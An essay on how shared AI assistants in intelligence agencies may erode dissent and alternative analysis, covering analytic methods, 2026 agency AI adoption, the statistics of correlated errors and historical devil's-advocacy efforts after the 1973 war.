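# Preserving dissent and alternative analysis when every analyst consults the same AI model

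## Intelligence analysis, its methods of challenge, and the shared AI assistant

Intelligence analysis turns secret and public reports into judgments that officials can act on, such as what another government intends, how far a weapons programme has got, or whether a ceasefire will hold. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes this work in *AI and Expertise* as delegation. A minister cannot sit in on a rival cabinet's meetings, so she relies on a service that can get closer to do part of the observing and interpreting for her.

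An agency that settles on one reading of events tends to interpret later reports to fit it, and a minister who relies on that agency cannot easily tell. US agencies have spent some fifty years developing *alternative analysis*, the deliberate effort to produce explanations or forecasts other than the one an agency favours. Their analysts now also consult AI language models. If many analysts ask the same model the same question and get nearly the same answer, their views may converge before any formal challenge begins.

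### From raw reports to a finished estimate

Suppose a president asks whether Country X will attack its neighbour this year.

Analysis begins with raw reports. A satellite photographs tanks near the border, a listening post picks up a call between two colonels, a recruited source passes on what a deputy minister told her, and country X's newspapers print threats. Other people have already shaped what the analyst covering X reads, by choosing where to point the satellite and which search terms to use to sort the rest. How she then frames the question affects which evidence she considers. Asking "When will X attack?" instead of "Will X attack?" takes for granted that it will.

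Next she writes a draft that opens with a few key judgments, each with a probability, such as "an attack is likely (70 per cent)". She has also considered a bluff, an exercise and a limited seizure of one border district, but most of that thinking is left out of the draft. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* treats it as a serious loss that finished documents usually omit the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed.

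The analyst's supervisor and then a chain of editors check the draft's sourcing and logic, and shorten it. A good reviewer asks why X could not be bluffing, while a hurried one cuts the paragraph on bluffing because it makes the message less clear.

The draft then goes to other agencies for coordination, where their analysts can comment, ask for changes or refuse to agree. Analysts at the State Department, who work closely with diplomatic traffic, might put the chance of attack at 30 per cent. One side may persuade the other, or they may settle on "X may attack", a phrase vague enough to cover both 30 and 70 per cent, and the president never learns that they disagreed. State may instead insist on its own view. On a major question, the product is a *National Intelligence Estimate*, the US agencies' joint written judgment, in which an agency may record its disagreement. The president can then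 see that most agencies expect war, that one does not, and why. The president can't consider a doubt that the drafter never wrote down or an editor removed.

### Ways of building in challenge

Agencies have several ways of deliberately producing disagreement. *Devil's advocacy* means assigning someone to argue against the prevailing judgment, whether or not they believe their own argument. Here, a branch chief might ask one analyst to write the best available argument that X is bluffing. *Authentic dissent* is disagreement from someone who holds the view, like the State Department analysts above. The two can look identical in writing, but colleagues may find an argument easier to dismiss if they know it was assigned.

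*Competitive analysis*, also called Team A/Team B after a 1976 exercise on Soviet forces, gives two or more separate teams the same question and evidence. A *red cell* is a small unit outside the main analytic line that writes unconventional or contrarian papers, such as one on how X's president would plan a war that nobody expected. A *structured analytic technique* is a written procedure meant to expose an analyst's reasoning to challenge. The simplest is a key assumptions check, in which the analyst writes down an assumption, such as "X would never attack before the harvest", and then has to say what supports it.

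*Analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised, is the most elaborate of these techniques in common use. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then marks each item of evidence as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each explanation. She counts the inconsistencies for each explanation and rejects the explanations with the most. ACH is largely meant to stop her from counting the evidence *for* each explanation, as she naturally would, because a good deal of evidence fits every explanation.

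| Evidence | X will attack | X is bluffing to win concessions | X is holding an exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured divisions move to the border | C | C | C |
| Field hospitals take delivery of blood | C | I | I |
| X's envoys present demands with a deadline | C | C | I |
| X quietly withdraws its reserves from foreign banks | C | I | I |
| Artillery ammunition stays in rear depots | I | C | C |
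| **Inconsistencies** | **1** | **2** | **3** |

The tanks probably made the headlines, but they don't help the analyst choose between the hypotheses because they are consistent with all of them. The exercise hypothesis is rejected first, with three items against it. Attack has the fewest inconsistencies, but only one fewer than bluff. The next step in the technique is to find the cells on which the result depends. One of them marks sending blood as inconsistent with a bluff, yet a government that knows satellites are overhead might send blood precisely to make its bluff believable. If that cell changes from I to C, attack and bluff tie at one inconsistency each. The technique can also reject only hypotheses on the list, which leaves out the limited seizure of a border district that the analyst had considered earlier.

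### What a language model is, and where it touches the work

A language model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers use enormous quantities of text to adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of a word. To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Further training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that people rate highly. An *assistant* is a product built on such a model, usually with a chat window and often with a search tool that fetches documents for the model to use.

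Analysts who consult the same model use the same weights. They will get differently worded answers, because the model picks words and parts of words partly at random and because they phrase their questions differently, but the same tendencies shape those answers. The model learned these tendencies from text, so an interpretation that appears often in that text starts out more likely to appear in an answer than one that appears rarely.

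The assistant can enter the question about X at five points. When *framing the question*, the analyst may ask the assistant what possibilities to consider, and those it lists become the columns of her ACH table. When she is *finding sources*, the search tool ranks the reports, and she may never open the ones near the bottom. When *summarising*, the assistant condenses two hundred reports into a page and can easily leave out the one that doesn't fit the others. When *drafting*, it proposes the key judgments and perhaps a number, and she edits its text instead of writing her own from scratch. When *reviewing*, a supervisor uses an assistant to check the draft against the agency's standards. If the same assistant helped write the draft, it may overlook the same problems again.

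Suppose five analysts in five agencies each fill in the table alone, and each asks the same assistant whether a bluffer would send blood to field hospitals. They arrive at the coordination meeting with matching tables. All five have copied the assistant's answer into the cell that decides the matter, but everyone in the room sees five independent confirmations. Nobody has suppressed a dissent, because the analyst who would have marked the cell differently without the assistant never did so.

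### What agencies use in late 2026

Two years ago, a shared AI assistant was mostly hypothetical. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (SCSP and ASPI, 2024), a joint project of an American and an Australian policy institute, described managers who had banned or limited generative AI. The CIA was already introducing it in 2024, though its chief technology officer likened it to a crazy, drunk friend (Bajak, 2024, *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*).

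The clearest official account since then came from the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, in a speech on 9 April 2026. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He said AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against standards of tradecraft, the profession's term for its working methods. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that he promised the coworkers on every analytic platform within two years. Semafor's headline claims more than Ellis did in the remarks Defense One relayed. He said that AI generated the report,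 but not how much people did before or after.

The coworkers were a plan as of April, but the CIA's Osiris tool is already in use. The Cipher Brief describes it as a platform that uses language models to condense large volumes of open-source material and lets analysts ask a chatbot about the results. Ujasusi's *CIA’s First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report*, a blog post and so a weaker source, reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies share Osiris. If that is right, Osiris is the closest known thing to a single assistant for the whole US intelligence community, although it covers public material, not secrets.

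*NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the cybersecurity chief of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, said AI would make work that now takes days or weeks go much faster. Less is public about allies. Semafor reports that Britain's MI6 was using AI in 2024. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA's British counterparts have said they can access Mythos, a powerful model that the company Anthropic has held back from general release, through the UK's AI Security Institute. Access through a testing body may have little to do with the tools British analysts use in their work.

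The number of suppliers has been politically contested. Until recently Anthropic was the only vendor approved for classified military use, according to The Star's *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud* (2026). Early in 2026 the company refused to lift its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary declared its products a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic sued, but in September a federal appeals court ruled that the Pentagon could blacklist the company, according to a *Washington Post* report noted in Svendsen's *On @Intstrategist's Radar* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* nonetheless describes Anthropic's Mythos as in use at the NSA under an exception.

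That memo is NSPM-11, the national security memorandum Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It makes using several suppliers official policy. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to rapidly adopting the most advanced models from multiple vendors, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) quotes the memorandum's claim that earlier administrations "fostered dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, is building systems that let it switch between models from different makers, according to its chief AI officer in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). By August an NSA official wanted access to "all" AI models, according to the headline of DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), though the setting was a government programme for testing models rather than for supplying them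 to analysts.

It is not literally true that every analyst consults the same model. The official statements describe several vendors, a policy of adding more, and a CIA rollout still under way. None of them gives the number of analysts who use an assistant, how often they use it, or which model each platform uses.

A narrower claim is probably closer to true, though it is an inference: on a given day, all the analysts on a team may well be using the same assistant, because they can use only what their agency has cleared for their classified network. The stated reasons for having many vendors also don't include variety of judgment. Ellis said the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it, and the June memorandum seeks assurance that a supplier cannot interrupt operations. An agency can meet both aims by keeping a second vendor under contract. It can then switch its entire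 workforce to that vendor's model over a weekend, without analysts ever using different models at the same time. Even if two analysts did consult different models on the same question, the models might agree with each other far more than two people would.

### The argument over what this does to analysis

Debora Pfaff, an associate professor at National Intelligence University, makes the case for concern in the June 2026 issue of *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. She argues that earlier technologies changed what went into analysis, through more sensors, more data and faster processing, but left the deliberation to people. Generative AI takes part in the deliberation, and does so early, by shaping how an analyst frames a problem and which options she sees. Pfaff draws on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, which locates thinking in the whole arrangement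 of people, tools and documents. On this view, an AI that helps shape every draft changes how the whole arrangement thinks.

Several harms follow, she argues. Confident prose leads analysts to give the machine's assessments too much weight, and under time pressure they may accept them without a fight. Junior analysts lose some of the back-and-forth with mentors through which they learn judgment. And AI may push analysts towards the most common or mainstream interpretation, against professional standards that prize dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques. She makes five recommendations:

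1. Analysts should mark off what AI contributed to a product and describe the prompts they used.
2. Agencies should emphasise or enforce requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques.
3. Agencies should use several models together with human judgment, so that the tools do not all push the same way.
4. Analysts should get training in AI's invented facts, biases and overconfidence.
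5. Agencies should keep audit logs, add validation steps and hold after-action reviews that trace wrong assessments back to AI where AI was the cause.

In her short research note, Pfaff infers convergence by reasoning and does not measure it. Her second and third recommendations address disagreement directly, but the first and fifth may prove more valuable because they would produce records an agency could use to check whether she is right. She also claims that AI cannot think, and as support she cites models' answers to questions about their own reasoning, which are poor evidence either way. Her worry about convergence doesn't depend on that claim, because even a model that reasoned superbly would give the same interpretation to everyone who asked.

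Agency leaders' first concern is the harm done by waiting. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said the CIA used to need up to 24 months to buy a new technology and at least nine more to assess its security, by which time it was out of date. The agency now aims to finish most purchases within six months. In his view, no approach is free of risk, so the CIA will take "smart risks" and correct course as it goes. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns more starkly that without change, the agencies could be obsolete before they know it.

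Ratcliffe said that only people can decide which path to follow, and Ellis said the AI coworkers won't do the analysts' thinking for them. But Ellis also described the coworkers as helping to draft key judgments, which are where an analyst commits herself to attack rather than bluff, and to 70 per cent rather than 30. These reassurances hold if drafting is clerical, but not if people mostly find out what they think by writing it, as many analysts would say they do. In that case the assistant takes part in the thinking even if a human signs the result. Two years earlier, Brown (2024) urged caution in *The Incalculable Element* and thought AI might take on routine updates and summaries. That is safer than having it help draft key judgments, though a summary can also leave out a report that doesn't fit.

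Some practitioners think AI could *protect* alternatives. *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that analysts cut their reasoning down to a short document because they lacked the time and means to record the rest. With good tools, they could log every hypothesis and how they weighed each source, and officials could search the log. The State Department's 30 per cent would remain in the log however the estimate was worded. The log would address the losses in drafting and review, but it would help less with the matching tables, because it can preserve only the alternatives that somebody thought of.

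The two camps would also use the hours that AI saves differently. The Cipher Brief points out that an analyst may get machine-generated correlations in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate and for managers to approve, and it urges leaders to redesign those steps. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), by current and former CIA digital staff, argues for teams of humans and machines and proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time. Some of the wait for coordination and approval is surely waste, but some of it is time the State Department uses to read the draft and object. An agency could use the saved hours for a second team or a longer argument, or for more reports. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, expects digital platforms that reward speed to make deep understanding and restraint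 gradually harder to sustain, and warns that the pressure rarely shows up as immediate error.

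## Theory: how shared advice can improve each analyst and worsen the group

Advice can make every member of a group more accurate while making their combined judgment less accurate. Each of the five analysts who copied the assistant's answer into her ACH table may well have made a more accurate table than she would have alone. The estimate they agreed on at the coordination meeting could still be worse than it would have been without the assistant.

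### Averages, and what advice does to them

Suppose three analysts estimate how many mobile missile launchers Country X has moved to the border. The true number is 60, and their estimates are 20, 40 and 90. The average is 50, which is off by 10, while the best individual estimate is off by 20.

An identity explains why the average does so well. The gap between an analyst's estimate and the truth is the gap between her estimate and the group average, plus the gap between the average and the truth. Square that sum for each analyst, then average over the group. The cross terms cancel, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives:

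**squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates**

The analysts' squared errors are 1,600, 400 and 900, which average 967. The variance of their estimates is 867. The difference is 100, which is the square of 10, the error of their average estimate.

Now each analyst privately asks the same assistant, gets the answer 45, and moves halfway towards it.

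| | Estimates | Average | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20, 40, 90 | 50 | 967 | 867 | 100 |
| After | 32.5, 42.5, 67.5 | 47.5 | 373 | 217 | 156 |

All three analysts were right to listen to the assistant, because its answer was closer to the true value of 60 than any of theirs. Each analyst's estimate is now closer to 60, but the average of their estimates has moved further away, from 50 to 47.5. The analysts' average squared error fell by 594 and the variance of their estimates fell by 650, so the group's squared error rose by the difference, 56.

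Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, apply the same analysis to conversation between people. They reanalysed 2,236 trials from six published experiments in which participants gave an estimate, learned what others thought, and estimated again. The variance of the estimates fell in 90 per cent of the trials. People who revised their estimates usually became more accurate, often even when their group's average got worse. The exception was a highly centralised network, where a few people had most of the influence. When the average worsened there, people who revised were about as likely to lose accuracy as to gain it.

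An assistant that everybody consults is about as central as an adviser can be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new form of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source. When colleagues all move equally towards one another, their individual estimates improve on average and the group's average stays the same, but when analysts move towards an assistant's answer, the group's average moves towards it too.

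Whether that helps depends on the direction of the assistant's error as well as its size. If the assistant had answered 85, it would have been off by 25 instead of 15. The analysts would have moved to 52.5, 62.5 and 87.5, and their average of 67.5 would have been off by 7.5. The less accurate answer helps more here because it errs in the opposite direction from the group. Nobody can know the direction of the errors in advance on a single question, but it is possible to measure how often two judges err in the same direction over many questions.

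### How many analysts twenty analysts are worth

*Error correlation*, written r, is how far two judges are wrong on the same questions in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Take N analysts whose errors average out to zero over many questions, each with the same error variance σ². When their errors are added together, the variance of the total contains N terms of σ², one for each analyst, and N(N − 1) terms of rσ², for the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the error variance of their average, σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For n fully independent analysts it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of analysts*:

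**n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)**

| Error correlation | Twenty analysts count as | Most that any number of analysts can count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column is 1/r. If an agency's analysts make errors that correlate at 0.7, hiring a thousand more would still leave it with the equivalent of fewer than two independent opinions. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived limits of this kind and called them remarkably low. The formula assumes that all the analysts are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. No real group fits these assumptions exactly, but the formula can still be a fair approximation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine language models counted as about 2.2 independent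 judges, and a method that doesn't assume equal correlations gave almost the same figure.

The formula also shows how much the advice must improve individual analysts' accuracy to offset the independence it removes. Suppose twenty analysts have an error correlation of 0.2, and a shared assistant raises it to 0.7. Beforehand, the error variance of their average is 0.24 times that of one analyst. Afterwards, it is 0.715 times one analyst's new error variance. For the average to stay as accurate as before, individual error variance must fall to 0.24/0.715, or about a third of its old value, which means cutting the typical error by about 42 per cent. If the assistant only halved each analyst's error variance, every analyst would have good reason to be pleased with it, but the error variance of their average would rise by about half.

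### Five reports from one source

Dependence between reports can mislead a reader even if nobody takes an average. Suppose an official thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that X will attack, which is odds of 1 to 3. She then receives five reports, each three times as likely to appear if X is going to attack as if it is not. If the reports are independent, each one triples the odds, so together they multiply the odds by 243, to 81 to 1, or about 99 per cent. If all five rest on one source, they should count as one report, so the odds triple only once, to 1 to 1, and the right answer is 50 per cent.

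This is *false corroboration*. Agencies already know one form of it, in which several reports come from one informant, as much of the pre-war reporting on Iraq's supposed mobile weapons laboratories did. They trace reports to their origins partly to catch it. That check would miss the false corroboration in the five matching ACH tables, because the interpretation of the reports has a single origin even if the informants are unconnected.

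*Combining Overlapping Information* treats this as a problem for the decision maker, who must update on reports from experts who share information. If she knows how much they share, she can discount their reports accordingly, and 50 per cent is a good answer. She makes a mistake if she treats dependent reports as independent. If analysts marked what AI contributed to a product, as Pfaff proposes, she would at least know that the overlap exists, though not how large it is.

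Assuming that the models are independent does the most harm when they all agree, because readers are then most confident. Kohli found that when the nine models agreed on whether one sentence follows from another, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, and so wrong about once in eleven. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time when they agreed, and so wrong about once in ten thousand.

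### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for trusting a majority over an individual. It assumes that people voting on a yes-or-no question are each more likely to be right than wrong, and that they err independently. If so, a majority is more reliable than one voter, and its reliability rises towards certainty as the group grows. If each analyst is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 65 per cent of the time, in a group of eleven 75 per cent, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

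The 101 analysts now get an assistant that is right 70 per cent of the time. They all adopt its answer on half the questions and work independently on the rest. Each analyst's accuracy rises from 60 to 65 per cent, but the majority's falls from 98 to 84. Recruiting more analysts can't raise the majority's accuracy above 85 per cent, because on half the questions every analyst gives the assistant's answer.

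Analysts were never fully independent. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's independence premise requires the truth to be the latest common cause of all the votes. In most courtrooms and many expert panels, the latest common cause is a shared body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors makes it more certain that the jury will be misled. Analysts who read the same intercepts are already in this position. A shared assistant adds another common cause between the evidence and the vote.

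Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between Condorcet's two premises, that voters are independent and that they are competent. An agency therefore can't simply insist on both. Shared training, a shared archive and a good shared assistant all make analysts more competent, but they also make analysts more likely to make the same mistakes.

### A more accurate algorithm that lowers the total

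The losses so far have come from pooling judgments, but Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a loss without pooling. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same set of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's evaluator. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Total welfare is the combined value of the two hires.

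If both firms use the algorithm, the first to hire takes its top choice and the second gets its second choice. Neither hires an excellent candidate whom the algorithm wrongly ranked seventh. If the second firm used its own evaluator, it would hire from the top of a new ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under many common assumptions about ranking errors, the second firm does better on average with a new ranking that is as accurate as the algorithm's. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first name on either list tends to be a better candidate than the second name on that same list.

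The firms use the algorithm anyway. If an algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the human evaluators and gradually improves, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator. The firm would do better still if the rival went back to its human evaluator, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate behind. Both firms would therefore gain if both went back. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, yet both would still be better off if neither had it. Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down every driver, has the same structure.

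The effect can be small. In an example with three candidates, total welfare was about 4 per cent lower with the shared algorithm. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's payoff was about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The effect also depends on the type of errors in the rankings. Under the Plackett-Luce model, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In one case with fifteen candidates, a firm did better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. A sufficiently accurate algorithm also raises total welfare, so the loss occurs only when the algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators by a limited margin.

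In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove that when firms choose their advice selfishly, total welfare is always at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms and advice sources. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg cited earlier.) They conclude that monoculture is "not that bad". Half is a worst case, and the typical loss may be much smaller. The bound requires candidates' values to be non-negative and, roughly, each source to be more likely than not to rank any two candidates in the right order. If sources are systematically wrong, the bound weakens as the bias grows, and in the extreme there is no bound. This matters for intelligence work because an adversary who practises deception is trying to make the less likely explanation look more likely.

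The closest match to the hiring model in an agency is probably two collection teams choosing leads to pursue. If both use the same assistant's ranking, they take its first two leads and never pursue the one it underrates. The hiring model fits probability estimates less well because one firm's hire removes a candidate from the pool, whereas any number of analysts can hold the same view.

### The case for letting analysts converge

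These results assume that somebody pools the judgments or that the analysts compete for the same options, and often neither is true. If an official reads one analyst's paper, its accuracy depends on which analyst happened to write it. In the launcher example, the assistant cut the average squared error of a single estimate from 967 to 373, which benefits an agency that publishes only one desk's estimate. Much of the variation between analysts is also noise. The same reports might lead one analyst to 40 per cent and another to 70 because the two read them in a different order. An official who reads only one paper loses nothing if the assistant removes that kind of disagreement.

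Disagreement is not valuable in itself, either. Variance has a minus sign in the error identity, but it does not change independently of individual error, so a more varied group is not necessarily more accurate. Adding a fourth analyst who estimates 250 launchers to the original three raises variance about ninefold and the squared error of the average from 100 to 1,600. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) presents a similar case, in which diversity more than triples and squared error grows more than fortyfold. It argues that the identity reveals little about diversity's effect unless ability is held constant.

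Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, checked this against forecasts of US economic output that professional economists had made since 1968. Greater spread among the forecasts was associated with *larger* errors in their average. Across the economic indicators they studied, the average beat most individual forecasters in fewer than 70 per cent of cases, a much weaker advantage than enthusiasts for crowds suggest.

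Weakly correlated errors help an average, and they are different from spread. Douven (2026) draws this distinction in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* and tests it by training a formula to combine fifteen language models' forecasts. The formula tended to give more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others', and each model's own accuracy had little effect on its weight. The relationship was loose and based on only fifteen models, but it fits the theory that a fourth analyst who makes her own mistakes can improve the group, while one who merely guesses wildly will usually harm it.

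We can use the earlier example of twenty analysts with an error correlation of 0.2 to work out how accurate a shared assistant must be before analysts should follow it. Suppose each analyst's error variance is 1, and they all move halfway towards an assistant whose errors are unrelated to theirs.

| | One analyst's error variance | Error correlation | Effective number | Error variance of the average |
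|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consulting | 1.000 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 0.240 |
| After, if the assistant's error variance is 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.47 | 2.0 | 0.185 |
| After, if the assistant's error variance is 0.9 | 0.475 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.285 |

In both cases each analyst improves greatly and the effective number of analysts falls by more than half. But the more accurate assistant improves the average, while the less accurate one harms it. The threshold between the two outcomes is 0.72. So neither a fall in the effective number nor a rise in individual accuracy shows whether an assistant helps or harms the average.

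The group's accuracy also depends on how much weight analysts give the assistant. If every analyst moves halfway towards its answer, their average does too, as if the agency had averaged the analysts' own estimates and then given the assistant's answer a weight of 50 per cent. Even the less accurate assistant would help at its best weight, about 21 per cent, reducing the error variance of the average from 0.24 to 0.19. But when analysts consult the assistant privately, nobody chooses the group's weight or knows what the analysts would have estimated on their own.

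*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a single person deciding with AI advice. Taking more of the advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, even if the person is poor at telling good advice from bad, but it can hurt when the person is more accurate. In the paper's experiments, combining answers that people and the AI had reached separately did better than giving people the AI's answer as advice.

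The table probably overstates the assistant's value in one respect, because it treats the assistant's errors as unrelated to the analysts'. A model trained on human writing is likely to share some of people's mistakes, which makes its advice less useful to them.

### What the dissent is for

Whether convergence is harmful therefore depends on what an agency wants from disagreement. It may want a more accurate average estimate, a measure of how uncertain the answer is, or warning of a rare disaster.

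The error identity, the effective number and Condorcet's theorem all concern the accuracy of a pooled judgment, so they apply directly when the goal is a better average. An agency that knew its analysts' error correlations could use these formulas to work out whether an assistant was worth having.

They only partly cover the value of disagreement as a signal of uncertainty. The finding that wider spread goes with larger errors supports disagreement here, because the spread could have warned a reader to trust the economists' average less, even though it didn't improve that average. In the launcher example, the assistant cut the typical distance between an estimate and the average from 29 to 15, but the average itself got worse. The narrower spread would have made the reader more confident in a less accurate average.

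*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) works out this use of disagreement for fourteen AI advisers answering yes-or-no questions. It counts a split as visible when at least two advisers are on each side. If the advisers err independently, nearly every very hard question, where each adviser is right 51 per cent of the time, produces a visible split. On easy questions, where each is right 89 per cent of the time, only 47 per cent do. A split is therefore a usable sign of difficulty. The paper then simulates correlated advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time:

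| Correlation between advisers | Questions with a visible split | Chance that all fourteen are wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | about 1 in 20 million |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 63% | about 1 in 70 |

At a correlation of 0.5, unanimous error, which gives the reader no warning, has become some 300,000 times more common. Most questions still produce a split, so she might think the warning system is working.

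The formulas largely fail to cover warnings of rare disasters, because the differences that matter barely change the squared error. Suppose nineteen analysts put the chance of a surprise attack at 0.5 per cent and one puts it at 30 per cent. Their average is about 2 per cent. If an attack would cost a hundred times as much as putting the army on alert, and an alert would prevent the loss, the minister should order one whenever the chance of attack is above 1 per cent. If the twentieth analyst then consults the assistant that the others use and drops to 0.5 per cent, the average falls to 0.5 per cent and the minister no longer orders the alert.

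If 2 per cent was right, her expected loss is twice the cost of the alert. The *Brier score*, the usual measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. It would worsen by about 0.0002, too little for any agency to notice in its records. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, make the general point that point error alone isn't enough to compare a delayed warning with a poorly calibrated probability.

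The twentieth analyst also had a reason for her estimate of 30 per cent. Perhaps she had noticed blood supplies going to the field hospitals. A minister who heard that reason could order another satellite pass over the hospitals without having to accept her estimate.

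## Historical cases: devil's advocates, Team B, the Red Cell and the Iraq estimate

A doubt like the twentieth analyst's helps a minister only if it reaches her and she takes it seriously. American, Israeli and Dutch agencies have all tried to make this happen, usually after a disaster. Their experience is the best-known evidence on when official dissent works, though most of it concerns failures. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, a paper from the CIA's school for analysts, observes that neither the agency's analysts nor their critics keep a tally of successful warnings.

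Investigating only failures can make dissent look more reliable than it is. Suppose an agency makes 100 major judgments and gets 90 right. Commissions investigate the ten failures and find that in eight of them a manager overruled someone who objected. Nobody investigates the 90 successes. If managers also overruled an objector in 70 of those, objections accompanied 80 per cent of the failures and 78 per cent of the successes, and an objection would be almost useless as a guide to which judgments were wrong.

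Successful warnings are also hard to recognise. In the spring of 1973 Israel mobilised some of its forces against a possible Egyptian attack, and no attack came. The mobilisation may have deterred Egypt, or Egypt may not have intended to attack. Many Israelis remembered the episode as an expensive false alarm, and the head of military intelligence, who had thought war unlikely, gained credibility that he used that autumn.

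None of the cases below has a comparison group, because no agency produced the same estimate both with and without a challenger. The cases can show how dissent gets lost, but not how much accuracy an agency gains by protecting it.

### Colby's automatic challenge

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Two days earlier, the US intelligence agencies' joint watch report had called major hostilities unlikely, and a CIA bulletin dated the day of the attack said that for Syria's normally cautious president "a military adventure now would be suicidal". The agencies had seen Syria massing troops, but they had heard from a Syrian officer that it was doing so because it feared an Israeli attack.

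Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, thought the failure was more in interpreting facts than in finding them. William Colby, who had become director of central intelligence a month before the war, agreed and told Kissinger that the agencies had to build in "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus".

His staff worked on the idea for a year. General Daniel Graham, who ran the staff, had one of his officers play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, and the staff tried the role three times in all. Graham suggested that an estimate that passed unanimously year after year might carry an annex with an artificial dissent, clearly labelled as such. In November 1974 the staff finished a formal proposal, based mainly on interviews with current and former managers of analysis, the people whose papers a devil's advocate would argue against.

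Most of them disliked it. Several argued that the analysts and branch chiefs who prepare a draft should challenge it early, and that a separate unit would do this worse. Others thought the role was artificial and that an advocate drifts towards extreme positions, partly because everyone, including him, knows he is acting. One officer asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a second position that the agencies had no grounds to believe. George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers (the senior officials responsible for estimates), expected devil's advocacy to confuse policymakers. In a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy", he added that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are.

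Carver had a point. Someone whose job is to argue against every consensus will do so whether the consensus is right or wrong, so his disagreement alone should not change a reader's odds that it is right. She should change them only if he turns up a fact or an argument that she had missed.

Richard Shryock, who led the staff's post-mortems on intelligence failures, wanted a challenger who would mainly serve the analysts by pointing out what they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed. He cared less about expertise than distance, and wanted someone who lacked the professionals' preconceptions, felt no pressure from colleagues' agreement, and did not read every scrap of current intelligence.

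The proposal's options ranged from a temporary challenger to a new office as large as the national intelligence officers' own. The staff noted that managers were generally most willing to accept the options least likely to have a real impact. In February 1975 Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate on any paper that was unusually significant, made clearly controversial judgments, or could do serious damage if wrong. The holder of Carver's post would decide when to appoint this officer, so the proposal's sharpest critic would have controlled its use.

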